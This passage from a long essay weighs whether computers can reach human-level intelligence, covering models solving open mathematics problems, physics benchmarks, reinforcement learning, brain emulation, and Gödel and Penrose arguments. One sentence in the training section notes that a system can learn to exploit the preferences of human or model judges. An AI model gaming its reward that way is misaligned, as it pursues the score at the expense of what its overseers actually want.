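Landgrebe and Smith do not claim that bad benchmarks prove their case. A compromised test doesn't show that a model lacks the ability being tested. They also concede that models make measurable progress on tests designed to resist contamination. Their prediction needs to be checked with a test whose answers could not have leaked into the training data.

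### Problems nobody had solved

Open problems in mathematics come close to this ideal. Nobody knows the answers, so they can't be in the training data, and developers can't tune a model to match them.

In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among *n* points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Four points can form at most five such pairs, a maximum they reach when they are the corners of two equilateral triangles that share a side. For large numbers of points, Erdős used a square grid. With a spacing of one unit, each point away from the edge has four partners. With a spacing of 1/√65 it has 16, because 65 is a sum of two squares in two ways (1 + 64 and 16 + 49) and each way gives eight directions. Finer grids can give still more partners, but the number grows very slowly. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does much better, meaning that for any fixed δ above zero, the number of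 pairs stays below *n*^(1+δ) once *n* is large enough.

In May 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model disproved Erdős's conjectured limit by showing that arbitrarily large sets of points can have more pairs than it allows. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* says the company found the disproof while evaluating the model. The Decoder reported that month that nine outside mathematicians had verified it.

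By July, Anthropic's model Fable had helped to refute the Jacobian conjecture, which dates from 1939. The conjecture was that a map made of polynomials can be undone by another such map whenever its Jacobian determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere. This determinant measures how much the map stretches or shrinks a tiny region around each point. For example, the map that sends (*x*, *y*) to (*x* + *y*², *y*) has determinant 1 everywhere, and the map that sends (*u*, *v*) to (*u* − *v*², *v*) undoes it.

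Fable's counterexample shows that the Jacobian conjecture is false in three or more dimensions. To check a three-dimensional counterexample, you calculate nine derivatives, combine them into the determinant and confirm that every variable cancels out. You then confirm that the map sends two different points to the same place, so no map could undo it. Readers can therefore verify the result without trusting the model or the company behind it. In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (July 2026), the mathematician Terence Tao noted that the counterexample is extremely quick to verify and that brute force would have been very unlikely to find it.

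OpenAI next published solutions to, or substantial progress on, ten old problems. According to the company, as quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, people turned the model's arguments into manuscripts with the model's help. The model then translated the proofs into Lean, a language in which a program checks every step. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) pointed out that OpenAI had not said how many other problems the model had tried and failed to solve.

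On October 6, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts with solutions or progress on 372 problems. Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *New Math from OpenAI* that the model had tried about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each, so it solved or made progress on about 9 percent of them. OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day because of a sign error, according to Retraction Watch. The Xena Project, which promotes computer-checked mathematics, found machine-checkable proof code in about 45 percent of the manuscripts.

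The nine percent score was on problems that human experts had failed to solve. On December 4, an internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, one of the main open problems in topology. It constructed exotic spheres, spaces that one can match to the ordinary four-dimensional sphere continuously but not smoothly. The main result has a proof in Lean.

The models surely recombined techniques from the papers they trained on, as mathematicians do, but nobody had combined those techniques in that way before. An argument whose every step passes a proof checker is a proof, so the results are not decoys, the term van Rooij and colleagues use for AI systems that merely look like human minds.

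### Fifty unpublished calculations

Famous problems show what models can do at their best. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tests how reliable they are on ordinary research, using 50 theoretical physics problems collected from specialists. Each answer had to be easy to check, hard to guess and impossible to look up. Some problems came from physicists' private notes, but more often a physicist changed a calculation from a recent paper so that the published answer would not help. A world expert could solve a typical problem in about a day or less.

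One problem is to find the Page time, roughly the moment from which information can start to come back out, for a black string, which is a black hole stretched along an extra dimension. A published paper had solved a similar problem in a five-dimensional spacetime, and the new problem has four dimensions. Solving it requires finding the paper, adapting its equations to four dimensions, and writing a program that solves them without breaking down at the end points, where the equations become singular. One of the earlier paper's authors needed about a day to do this.

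Two correct formulas can look very different, so Chandra and colleagues simplified grading by asking for numerical answers. One question was about the rate at which hypothetical particles called axions turn into light inside a solid. The researchers specified the axion's mass and speed and the material's properties, then compared the model's answer with their own.

GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of the 50 problems with web access, at an average cost of under $3, and 46 without it. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 46 either way. The open-weight model DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash solved 27 with the web and 25 without. The only problem that no model solved was to find an equation that produces a given curve, and Chandra and colleagues admit that its solution involves some play on the wording.

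They could not entirely rule out leaks, since some contributors had used AI tools in preparing their solutions. But they had at first marked several more of Astra's answers wrong, and when the specialists checked again, they found the mistakes in their own solutions. A model repeating leaked answers would have repeated those mistakes.

Chandra and colleagues call these "turn-the-crank" problems, which extend known methods to new cases. The problems therefore differed only modestly from the training data, but weaker models still made mistakes. On the black-string problem, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3 used the published formulas for five dimensions without adapting them. On another problem, Opus 5.5 used the starting values from a related paper it had found online instead of those in the question, though it used the correct values when it had no web access. Landgrebe and Smith would expect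 exactly these failures, but Astra avoided them, so they are not inevitable for systems of this kind.

### Outside mathematics

Sceptics have a good objection, which is that success in mathematics is weak evidence of success in a conversation, a company or a crowded kitchen. Mathematics is a closed domain, in which the rules stay the same and a checker can verify the result. In Landgrebe and Smith's terms, it deals with logic systems. The other settings have no fixed rules and no checker.

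This claim is plausible but narrower than the one they made in October. A new proof is also a token sequence that was absent from the training data. The evidence they cite for their prediction also comes from a closed domain. They cite *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), in which Parshin Shojaee and colleagues at Apple gave puzzles to the reasoning models of early 2025. One was the Tower of Hanoi, where the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one at a time, without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. Moving *n* discs takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so ten discs take at least 1,023. The models did well on small puzzles but failed completely beyond a certain size, although the rules had not changed.

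Alex Lawsen, an AI researcher, replied that some of the longer answers would have exceeded the models' output limits, and that some of the river-crossing puzzles in the same experiment had no solution. The failures may still show that those models could not follow a simple rule for long enough, but they are weak evidence about models that can now prove new theorems.

Tests in more open settings give mixed results. ARC-AGI-3 consists of small, unfamiliar games without instructions, so players must discover by experiment what the controls do and what counts as winning. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 99.9 percent. This result is hard to reconcile with the idea that models can't adapt to anything new, though each game's rules are fixed.

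Research is more open-ended than a game. *FrontierPhysics* (You, Ke and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on 56 projects that physicists had carried out themselves. For each project, an agent received a brief like one a supervisor might give at the start, and had up to ten hours to read the literature, choose a method, do the work and write a paper. To pass, it needed correct numerical results and a paper that met every requirement the physicist considered essential. Claude Opus 5.5 did best, getting correct numerical results in 45.8 percent of its runs and passing in 27.4 percent.

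The same two leading models that solved at least 46 of the 50 assigned calculations failed about three quarters of the time when they had to plan the research themselves. You and colleagues read all 168 of GPT-6 Astra's runs at one setting to find out why. In 48 percent of the failures, the reasoning was not rigorous enough. For example, an agent would check its result with a method that relied on the same wrong assumption, so the check could not reveal the error. In 34 percent, the agent lacked an expert's sense of what mattered and kept adjusting one setting when the fault lay elsewhere. Missing knowledge of physics was seldom the problem.

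These results support the sceptics up to a point, since they think machines lack judgement in unclear situations. But the pass rates are rising fast. At maximum effort, GPT-5.6 Sol passed 7.1 percent of its runs, and GPT-6 Astra, released about two months later, passed 23.2 percent. Claude Opus rose from 9.5 percent in version 5 to 27.4 percent in version 5.5, also about two months later. Scores held down by a mathematical limit should not rise this fast, unless they are about to level off for some reason that nobody has identified. Physicists had also published the research behind 18 of the projects, so some of it may have been in the training data. The original projects took people about 270 days on average.

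The physical world is harder to reduce to text. In *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (November 2026), the testing firm Artificial Analysis gave general-purpose language models control of a simulated humanoid and set them ten tasks. GPT-6.2 Astra did best, succeeding in 61 of 100 attempts. That failure rate is too high for a household robot, and real rooms are messier than simulated ones. The result is still evidence that machines can act outside the patterns of their text, because a model known mainly for writing and coding would otherwise probably have failed nearly every time.

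Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that the models designed three working electronic devices from scratch. Textbook knowledge alone does not guarantee that a circuit will work with real components. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, reports that Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, asked Fable 5.2 to start a profitable business and do original academic research, among other things. Mollick calls the result "jagged AGI", meaning close to general intelligence but very uneven.

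Landgrebe and Smith point instead to software in daily use. They write that models fail to account for how a whole system fits together, which raises maintenance costs and causes outages, such as Amazon's in March 2026. They accept the models as tools if people check the output. But programmers also review each other's work, so the need for review does not by itself distinguish machines from people. It is harder to say whether the models can learn to catch their own mistakes without a program to check them.

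### Training without human examples

The arguments against learning from data tend to assume that a model learns from a fixed record of what people have written or done. That record is limited. In *Will we run out of data?* (2024), Pablo Villalobos and colleagues at the research group Epoch AI estimated that there were about 300 trillion tokens of usable public text. They expected developers to use all of it between 2026 and 2032 if trends at the time continued.

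Developers have therefore turned to training that needs fewer human examples. In reinforcement learning, a model tries a task many times, a program scores the attempts, and training makes the successful choices more likely. If a model attempts a sum 16 times and gets it right 4 times, with 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, its average score is 0.25. In a simple version of the method, the training program subtracts this average from each score, which gives +0.75 for each correct attempt and −0.25 for each wrong one. It then raises the probability of every step in the correct attempts and lowers it for the wrong ones, in proportion to these numbers. Someone still has to supply the sum and a way to check the answer, but does not have to write out the working.

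DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess and Go in 2017 from the rules alone, by playing against itself. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek applied reinforcement learning to a language model without first giving it worked solutions. The model's accuracy on a mathematics competition for American school students rose from 15.6 to 71.0 percent. For AlphaProof, a system that writes proofs in the formal language Lean, DeepMind used a language model to turn about a million problems in ordinary language into some 80 million formal ones. A proof checker scored the system's attempts to solve them.

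A model that learns from its own attempts can encounter situations that no human text describes. As it improves, it reaches new situations, so its training data change too. This weakens the assumption that a finite record of human behaviour limits what a model can learn. Distribution shift can still occur, since the model may not have practised on the kinds of problems it later faces.

Researchers disagree about how much new ability reinforcement learning adds to language models. Yang Yue and colleagues reported in 2025 that models without this training solved at least as many problems as models with it when allowed hundreds of attempts at each problem. In their experiments, the training mostly made models more reliable at finding answers they could already find occasionally. That would not explain the skill of AlphaZero, which began with random moves, whereas language models first learn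 from a great deal of human text.

Training models on text generated by other models carries a different risk. Ilia Shumailov and colleagues showed in 2024 that if each generation of models trains only on the output of the previous one, rare facts and phrasings disappear and the text eventually becomes nonsense. Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues found in the same year that this did not happen when developers kept the original human text and added the generated text to it. A checker can also help by removing wrong answers before the next model trains on them.

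Developers have reliable checkers for proofs, games and much of programming, but not for whether a reply is tactful or a decision is wise. For these, they still depend on human judgements or on other models, and a system can learn to exploit the preferences of either, so Goodhart's law applies to training as much as to benchmarks.

Landgrebe and Smith also argue that AI will never acquire the practical know-how people use to handle objects and move about, because nobody could ever supply data on it. But children learn it by trying things and seeing what happens, not from a written record. A robot can do the same, thousands of times faster in a simulator than in a real room, though it then has to adjust to the difference between simulated and real friction.

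## The argument that the brain is physical and can therefore be simulated

A network that learns from text or from practice has to acquire its abilities. A simulated brain would start with the abilities of the brain it copied, so nobody would need to work them out from records of behaviour. The argument that such a simulation is possible goes like this:

1. The human brain is a finite physical system.
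2. A computer can simulate any finite physical system as precisely as anyone needs.
3. A precise enough simulation of a brain would respond to what it sees and hears in the way a brain does.
4. Therefore, a computer could do what a human brain does.

The argument is about behaviour, so it leaves open whether the simulation would be conscious. It is also about what is possible in principle, so it could be sound even if the computer had to be larger than the solar system, or if nobody could ever measure a brain well enough to write the program.

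### From Turing to Chalmers

An early version of this argument appears in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, the paper in which Turing (1950) proposed the Turing test. He was answering the objection that a digital computer jumps between separate states, while the nervous system varies smoothly, and a small error in information about the size of an incoming nerve impulse may make a large difference to the size of the outgoing one. Turing agreed that the nervous system is not a digital machine. According to *Alan Turing and Neural Computation* (2022), he had written in 1948 that brains are probably continuous machines, though "very similar to much discrete machinery".

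Turing denied that the difference between a continuous machine and a digital computer would show in their typed answers. His example was the differential analyser, an early calculating machine that represented numbers by continuous quantities, such as how far a shaft had turned. If asked for the value of π, it gives a slightly inexact answer, which a digital computer cannot predict exactly. Turing suggested that the computer could still give the right sort of answer by choosing at random between 3.12, 3.13, 3.14, 3.15 and 3.16, with probabilities of 0.05, 0.15, 0.55, 0.19 and 0.06. Someone who saw only the typed answers would find it very hard to tell the two machines apart.

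A digital computer can imitate the analyser because anybody can have the analyser compute π a few hundred times and count how often each answer comes up. Nobody has a table of such frequencies for human conversation, so Turing's reply shows that continuity does not prevent imitation, but not that anyone can find the right program.

In *Quantum theory, the Church-Turing principle and the universal quantum computer*, the physicist David Deutsch (1985) proposed as a principle of physics that a universal computer can perfectly simulate every finite physical system that could exist. A universal computer can run any program, given enough memory. By "perfectly", Deutsch meant that no experiment on the inputs and outputs could distinguish the computer from the real system, even statistically. Physicists now call his proposal the Church-Turing-Deutsch principle.

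A Turing machine, an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape, cannot meet this standard if classical physics is true. A classical pendulum can hang at any angle, and there are more possible angles than finite descriptions to give a computer. A Turing machine can therefore only approximate the pendulum, though as closely as anyone likes. Deutsch instead described a universal quantum computer, whose bits can be in a superposition, a combination of 0 and 1. He showed that it could perfectly simulate any realistic system with a finite number of distinguishable states.

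Noise allows a computer to simulate a physical system perfectly. No real system is completely isolated from its surroundings, so its behaviour is always slightly random. A computer that can carry out only certain processes exactly can reproduce any noisier process that is a mixture of them, by choosing among them at random with the right probabilities. The behaviour of a perfectly isolated system is not a mixture of other processes, so the computer could only approximate it very closely.

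Deutsch's quantum computer can compute only those functions of whole numbers that a Turing machine can. An ordinary computer can simulate it, but may need an impractical amount of memory. Describing 300 quantum bits in full takes up to 2³⁰⁰ numbers, more than there are atoms in the observable universe.

Deutsch left open whether nature obeys his principle. He did point to a result from the theory of black holes, by which a system enclosed by a surface of area *A* has at most

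*N* = e^(*Ac*³/4*ħG*)

distinguishable states, where *c*, *ħ* and *G* are constants of nature. For a sphere 20 centimetres across, which is big enough to hold a brain, that is as many states as about 10⁶⁸ bits can label. The number is finite, as the principle requires, but it is no guide to how much detail a useful simulation would need.

Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, based their 2008 roadmap for brain emulation on a related claim, that a Turing machine can compute whatever a physical system can. They noted that this would not make the computation feasible, and they listed what else has to be true:

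- Brain activity is computable, or its uncomputable aspects make no relevant difference to behaviour.
- Modellers need to understand the brain's parts and how they interact, but not how the whole brain works.
- At some level of detail between atoms and the whole brain, a model can leave out everything smaller.
- Modellers can understand the parts at that level well enough, and a realistic computer can run the model.
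- It is enough to simulate the brain and some parts of the body.

Chalmers used the argument to predict that AI will exist within centuries unless a disaster, a ban or a lack of interest prevents it. He supports his premise that the brain is a machine by observing that every organ seems to consist of parts that obey laws and interact in lawful ways. He bases the premise that people will be able to emulate the brain on the claim that computers can simulate microscopic processes as closely as desired, and on the general progress of science. His last premise, that an emulated brain would be AI, is nearly true by definition, because he measures intelligence by behaviour and requires an emulation to reproduce only approximate patterns of behaviour.

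The premise about people's future abilities is the hardest to defend. Even if a computer could simulate any microscopic process from its laws and starting state, people might not be able to find out the starting state of a brain.

### Pencil-and-paper procedures and physical systems

The Church-Turing thesis is about what a person can calculate by following a fixed procedure, but people often cite it to defend the claim that computers can simulate any physical system. Alonzo Church and Turing each tried to define this kind of calculation in 1936, when a "computer" was a person who did sums with pencil and paper. The thesis is that a Turing machine can calculate anything that such a person could, given unlimited time and paper. Turing argued for it from the limits of a human clerk, who can take in only so many symbols at once and be in only finitely many states of mind. The thesis does not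 cover physical systems that aren't following instructions, such as a waterfall.

The philosopher John Searle (2002) wrote that "it follows trivially" from Church's thesis that a digital computer can simulate the brain's operations. His version of the thesis covers anything that can be described precisely enough as a set of steps, but the dispute is about whether anyone can describe a brain that way. Pigliucci (2013) quotes the philosopher Jack Copeland, who denies that the thesis implies that a computer can simulate the brain, even if science can fully explain the brain. In *Computationalism, the Church–Turing Thesis, and the Church–Turing Fallacy*, Piccinini (2007) concludes that the thesis does not support the view that inner computations explain our mental capacities.

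Another common argument is that no machine could compute more than a Turing machine, because Church, Turing and others started from very different definitions of computability that all turned out to cover the same functions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* calls this the "equivalence fallacy". All the definitions were attempts to capture what a person can calculate by rote, so their agreement is no evidence about what other physical systems can do.

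Deutsch said that his own principle goes further and is a claim about nature that evidence could count against. He pointed out that even calculators work only because the laws of physics happen to allow devices that add and multiply.

In *The Church-Turing Thesis*, Copeland and Shagrir (2019) distinguish three increasingly strong claims about physics that now go by similar names.

| Thesis | What it claims | A possible counterexample |
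|---|---|---|
| Modest | A Turing machine can compute whatever any physical computing device can | A computer runs forever on Earth while its user flies into a rotating black hole, where time passes so differently that the user learns the outcome within an hour |
| Bold | A Turing machine can simulate any finite physical system to any chosen accuracy | A wave has a starting state that a computer can calculate and a later state that none can |
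| Super-bold | A Turing machine can calculate every aspect of any physical system's behaviour | No program can decide, for every material of a certain artificial kind, whether there is a gap between its lowest energy level and the next |

Nobody knows whether the black-hole computer or the uncomputable wave is physically possible. Copeland and Shagrir find "not a shred of evidence" that even the super-bold thesis is false in the actual universe, but they think calling it true would be premature.

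The argument needs the bold thesis to hold only for brains. The materials example does not threaten it, because a computer may be able to simulate each step of a process without being able to answer every question about where the process leads. One Turing machine can follow another step by step, yet no program can predict for every Turing machine whether it will ever halt. Simulating a brain only requires computing each successive step. The brain also does not much resemble the black holes or specially prepared waves in the other examples.

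### How precise a copy has to be

Brains have continuous quantities, such as voltages, which in theory can make computation very powerful. Siegelmann and Sontag (1994), in *Analog Computation via Neural Networks*, proved that networks with a fixed number of units and infinitely precise real-number weights can solve some problems in polynomial time that no Turing machine can solve at all. Siegelmann (2003), in *Neural and Super-Turing Computing*, proposes such a model as a natural account of neural computing.

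The network stores the answers in the binary digits of a weight. Suppose the weight is 0.101 in binary, which is 5/8. Doubling it gives 10/8, which is at least 1, so the first digit is 1, and subtracting 1 leaves 2/8. Doubling again gives 4/8, which is less than 1, so the second digit is 0. Doubling once more gives exactly 1, so the third digit is 1. The network can repeat these steps to read as many digits as time allows.

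A network could in principle have a weight whose hundredth digit is 1 if the hundredth computer program eventually halts and 0 if it doesn't, and so on for every program. This number exists, though no program can calculate all its digits. A network with this weight could solve the halting problem by looking up the answers, but someone or something would first have to set the weight to exactly that number.

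The method also fails if there is any noise, because each doubling doubles the errors too. An error of one part in a million grows to about 1 after 20 doublings, so every digit beyond roughly the twentieth is lost. In 1998 Wolfgang Maass and Pekka Orponen proved more generally that even a very small amount of noise reduces such networks to the power of finite automata, which have a fixed number of internal states and are weaker than Turing machines. Noise blurs neighbouring states together, so only a finite number remain reliably distinguishable.

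Neurons are noisy because channels in the membrane open and close at random and synapses often fail to release their chemicals when a spike arrives. A neuron's voltage varies over roughly 100 millivolts. If noise shifts it by about a tenth of a millivolt, only around 1,000 levels can be reliably told apart, and ten bits are enough to record which one the neuron is at. Finer differences in voltage can't carry any usable information.

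Chaos complicates this, because even an error in the thirtieth decimal place may eventually change a decision. Sandberg and Bostrom accept that nobody could strictly simulate a chaotic brain, and mention that a system of just three neurons can be chaotic. They suggest a softer standard, that the model's errors should be smaller than the brain's own noise. The simulation will still diverge from the original brain, but the brain would also diverge from itself if it lived through the same day twice with different noise. The simulation therefore does something the person might have done. Turing applied the same standard to the differential analyser.

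Even if a model's error in each signal is smaller than the brain's own noise, those errors can add up to a larger one. Suppose a neuron receives 10,000 signals of equal strength. If each varies randomly and independently by about 10 percent, most of the variation cancels out, and the total varies by only about 0.1 percent. If a model makes every signal 1 percent too strong, the errors don't cancel, and the total is also 1 percent too strong, an error ten times larger than the random variation. Modellers would therefore have to check the behaviour of whole circuits as well as single synapses.

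### Known laws and unmeasured brains

Landgrebe and Smith have three replies to the physical argument. The first is that the Church-Turing-Deutsch principle is a conjecture. They add that modern physics doesn't support it because, with small exceptions, physics offers only very incomplete models, suited to artificial or idealised settings.

Nobody has proved Deutsch's principle that a universal computer can simulate any finite physical system, as Deutsch would agree. But much of what physicists don't understand, such as dark matter or the interior of black holes, has no known bearing on the brain, which is made of ordinary atoms at body temperature. Paul Dirac remarked in 1929 that physicists already knew the laws behind all of chemistry, but that the equations were too complicated to solve. Unless the brain relies on undiscovered physics, the argument doesn't require a principle that covers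 the whole universe.

Their main reply is about data. In quantum mechanics, the operator

*U*(*t*) = e^(−*iHt*/*ħ*)

turns the state of an isolated system now into its state a time *t* later. *H*, the Hamiltonian, describes the energies of the particles and the forces between them. To use the formula for a brain, one would need *H* and the starting state of about 10²⁶ interacting particles, as well as the surroundings with which the brain constantly exchanges energy and information. Landgrebe and Smith say that nobody has these or could measure them.

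The general form of *H* is known, since it mostly consists of the particles' energies of motion and the electrical forces between them. But at the level of particles, they are surely correct about the starting state, because quantum theory rules out measuring the complete unknown state of a single object. An ordinary computer couldn't store the result anyway, since a full description could take 2 to the power of 10²⁶ numbers even if each particle had only two possible states.

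Landgrebe and Smith accept that a computer could simulate a brain if somebody supplied the right equations and starting state. They disagree with Deutsch and Chalmers only about whether people can find these out, which depends on how much people need to know about the brain to simulate it.

Engineers rarely simulate anything particle by particle. Programmers can run an old video game on a new computer by reproducing what the old chip did to its ones and zeros, without modelling its electric currents. Physicists can predict how the light in a laser builds up and dies away without following each atom. A model can often replace small-scale events with a simple summary when they are much smaller or faster than the large-scale ones, a condition Sandberg and Bostrom call scale separation. Turbulence is the standard example of a system where this fails, because eddies of every size affect each other.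 Sandberg and Bostrom say that whole brain emulation is infeasible if the brain has no scale below which the details can be summarized in this way.

They list eleven possible levels of detail, from modules such as "memory" at the top to quantum interactions at the bottom. At a workshop in Oxford in 2007, most of the invited experts thought the right level lay between a network of spiking neurons and a model that also tracks voltages, ions and other chemicals within parts of each cell. Two thought a coarser model might be enough, and two others thought early emulations might have to include the states of individual protein complexes. The poll was informal, and none of the experts had ever seen an emulation.

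Some evidence suggests that a simulation could leave out some of the brain's physical detail. In 1952 Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley reproduced the shape and speed of the spike in a squid's axon without tracking individual ions, using only the voltage and three variables that describe how far the channels are open. Surgeons sometimes cool a patient below 20 °C and stop the circulation until electrodes on the scalp detect no brain activity, and patients usually wake up with their memories and personality. Memory and personality therefore can't be stored in the momentary pattern of voltages across the brain, so an emulation might not need to start from that pattern.

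On the other hand, Sandberg and Bostrom cite an experiment in which stimulating individual neurons influenced an animal's decisions about what it sensed. Small causes can therefore have large effects, and a model probably can't average over thousands of neurons without losing something. But a neuron is far larger than a molecule, so the experiment doesn't show that a model needs molecular detail.

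If synapses are the right level of detail, a model of the human brain needs to describe roughly 10¹⁴ of them, a trillion times fewer than the brain's 10²⁶ particles. Each synapse may need several numbers, and nobody has measured these for a whole human brain. Landgrebe and Smith could argue that nobody ever will, but they would need evidence about microscopes, recordings and costs, because the number of particles doesn't support that claim.

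Finally, they reply that even an exact simulation of one brain would not be a predictive model of an open environment. But a brain isn't a predictive model of its whole environment either. A person who walks into an unfamiliar kitchen finds out what is in the cupboards by opening them. A simulated brain with a camera and a robot arm could do the same, so the modellers would need to predict how the brain reacts to what it sees, but not what it will see. A simulation with no such inputs would be of little use, but a person cut off from all five senses would be limited in the same way.

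### The argument from Gödel's theorem

Other critics deny that thought is computable at all. The philosopher John Lucas did so in 1961, and Penrose developed the case in two books, published in 1989 and 1994. Their argument, in outline, runs as follows:

1. Suppose that some computer program *F* produces exactly the statements about whole numbers that human mathematicians can recognise as true.
2. Gödel showed how to construct from *F* a statement *G* that is true if, and only if, *F* never produces it.
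3. He also proved that if *F* is consistent, meaning that it never produces both a statement and its opposite, then *F* never produces *G*. So if *F* is consistent, *G* is true.
4. Mathematicians can follow this proof. They also know that *F* is consistent, because it produces only statements that they recognise as true.
5. They therefore recognise that *G* is true, although *F* never produces it. This contradicts the assumption about *F*, so no such program exists.

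If this is right, a simulation of a mathematician's brain would fail to reproduce something that mathematicians can do.

Turing had already answered an objection of this kind in 1950. He granted that any given machine will get some questions wrong or never answer them, but said nobody had proved that the human intellect is free of such limits. Someone who finds a question that one machine can't answer correctly has outdone only that machine, and another machine might answer it. He also thought that people give wrong answers too often themselves to take much pleasure in a machine's mistakes.

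Critics today usually dispute the claim that mathematicians know *F* is consistent. Gödel's proof shows only that if *F* is consistent, then *G* is true. The philosopher Hilary Putnam pointed out in 1960 that a machine can prove this too, and in 1986 Natarajan Shankar had a computer check a proof of Gödel's theorem. To conclude that *G* is true, mathematicians must also know that *F* is consistent. But by another of Gödel's theorems, a consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency, so if mathematicians are such a system, they can't prove theirs either.

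It also isn't obvious that human mathematicians are consistent. Gottlob Frege spent years building arithmetic on logical laws that seemed to him beyond doubt, until Bertrand Russell wrote to him in 1902 and showed that they led to a contradiction. A program that matched human mathematicians would also be immensely long, and a person who read it might not be able to tell that it described them, let alone whether it was consistent. The philosopher Paul Benacerraf concluded in 1967 that the argument doesn't rule out that we are machines, provided that we can't find out which ones.

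Lucas answered that people are not inconsistent in the way a faulty formal system is. In ordinary logic, everything follows from a contradiction, so an inconsistent system would prove that 2 + 2 = 5. People who discover a contradiction withdraw a claim, but a program can be written to do the same. Penrose answered that he meant what mathematicians could establish in principle, after correcting their mistakes. But no one has surveyed everything that ideal mathematicians could establish, so it is much less clear that anyone could recognise it as consistent.

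Gödel's theorem limits what a consistent system can prove, but it does not prevent a computer from imitating somebody who is sometimes wrong. A brain simulation calculates voltages and spikes rather than proving theorems, and the simulated person might say things that are false. Turing distinguished "errors of functioning", in which a machine breaks down, from "errors of conclusion", in which a machine that works perfectly produces a false statement. A simulation could calculate every voltage correctly while the person it simulates makes a mistake in algebra.

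Gödel himself drew a weaker conclusion in a 1951 lecture. He said that either the human mind surpasses every finite machine or there are problems about whole numbers that people can never solve. He hoped the first was true, but his theorem does not rule out the second.

### Quantum processes in the brain

If Penrose is right that mathematicians do something uncomputable, some physical process in the brain must be uncomputable too. Guerzhoy notes that on Penrose's view, thinking may still be computation in some sense, but of a kind that no Turing machine can perform. Ordinary quantum mechanics won't supply it, since Deutsch's quantum computer computes only the functions that a Turing machine can. Penrose therefore proposes new physics. In his theory, gravity makes a superposition collapse into one definite state after a time of about

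*τ* = *ħ*/*E*

where *E* is larger if the superposed states differ more in where their mass is. He suggests that the outcome of a collapse in the brain is neither random nor computable. With the anaesthetist Stuart Hameroff, he placed the process in microtubules, tiny protein tubes that help give cells their shape.

A superposition would have to last long enough for this to happen. Contact with the surroundings normally destroys superpositions quickly, a process called decoherence. The physicist Max Tegmark estimated in 2000 that a superposition in a microtubule would last about 10⁻¹³ seconds, and that a neuron could be in a superposition of firing and not firing for only about 10⁻²⁰ seconds. The brain processes associated with thought take between a thousandth and a tenth of a second, at least ten billion times longer.

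Hameroff and two colleagues, Scott Hagan and Jack Tuszyński, replied in 2002 that Tegmark had modelled a different kind of superposition from theirs. They estimated that theirs would last 10 to 100 microseconds, far longer than Tegmark's figure but still hundreds of times shorter than the 25 milliseconds that Penrose and Hameroff had in mind. The three suggested that shielding inside the cell might make the superposition last long enough.

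Later experiments have given the theory's supporters some encouragement. In 2024, Nathan Babcock, Philip Kurian and colleagues reported signs of superradiance in microtubules at room temperature. Superradiance is a quantum effect in which many molecules emit light together, faster than they would separately. That year, a team led by Michael Wiest gave rats a drug that stabilises microtubules, and found that an anaesthetic gas took about a minute longer to make them unconscious.

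The drug experiment suggests that microtubules play some part in anaesthesia. But microtubules also carry supplies around the cell, so the drug could have acted in other ways. The experiment also did not measure any quantum effect. Superradiance is a real quantum effect, but it occurs in response to ultraviolet light, and nobody has shown that neurons use it to process information.

Other experiments have produced evidence against the theory. In some versions of gravitational collapse, particles get tiny random kicks, which should make charged ones give off faint radiation. Sandro Donadi, Catalina Curceanu and colleagues looked for this radiation with a detector deep under the Gran Sasso mountain in Italy. They reported in 2021 that there was too little of it for the simplest version to be true. In a follow-up study the next year, researchers concluded that a theory of consciousness based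 on that version is highly implausible. Penrose's preferred version predicts no such radiation, so these results don't rule it out.

Even good evidence for long-lived superpositions in neurons would not show that the brain cannot be simulated. Such superpositions would make simulation on an ordinary computer harder, perhaps impossible in practice, but a quantum computer might be able to do it. Only uncomputable collapse would prevent both kinds of computer from simulating the brain, and no experiment has found evidence of this. Chalmers adds that if the brain does use such a process, engineers might learn to build devices that use it too. Penrose's argument would then rule out human-level intelligence in computers as we know them, but not in every kind of machine.

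## Neural networks fitted to single neurons and to the visual cortex

A premise of the argument from physics is that a computer can reproduce what each part of a brain does. Researchers have tested this on single neurons and patches of cortex by training neural networks to match the biological cells' output for the same input.

### The equations of a spike

Hodgkin and Huxley's equations from 1952 treat a neuron's membrane as an electrical circuit. The membrane stores charge, and current crosses it through channels that each admit one kind of ion. The voltage *V* changes like this:

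*C* d*V*/d*t* = *I* − *g*₁*m*³*h*(*V* − *E*₁) − *g*₂*n*⁴(*V* − *E*₂) − *g*₃(*V* − *E*₃)

*C* is the membrane's capacity to store charge, and *I* is the current arriving from outside. The other three terms are the currents through sodium channels, potassium channels and a constant leak. Each *g* measures how well those channels conduct when all are open, and each *E* is the voltage at which the ions stop flowing, about +50 millivolts for sodium and −77 for potassium. The variables *m*, *h* and *n* lie between 0 and 1 and describe how far the channels' gates are open. Each moves at its own speed towards a value that depends on the voltage.

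At rest the voltage is about −65 millivolts and nearly all the sodium channels are shut. If an input raises the voltage enough, *m* rises quickly and sodium flows in, which raises the voltage further and opens more channels. Within about a millisecond *h* falls, shutting the sodium channels, while *n* rises and lets potassium out, so the voltage drops again. The cube helps make the spike sudden, because *m*³ grows nearly 6,000-fold when *m* goes from 0.05 to 0.9.

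These equations describe one patch of membrane. A pyramidal neuron, the main excitatory cell of the cortex, has thousands of synapses spread over a large tree of dendrites. Modellers therefore divide the cell into hundreds of short segments, give each its own equations and let current flow between neighbours. In 2011, Etay Hay and colleagues published a well-known model of this kind based on a cell from layer 5 of a rat's cortex. A computer has to solve thousands of linked equations to run it.

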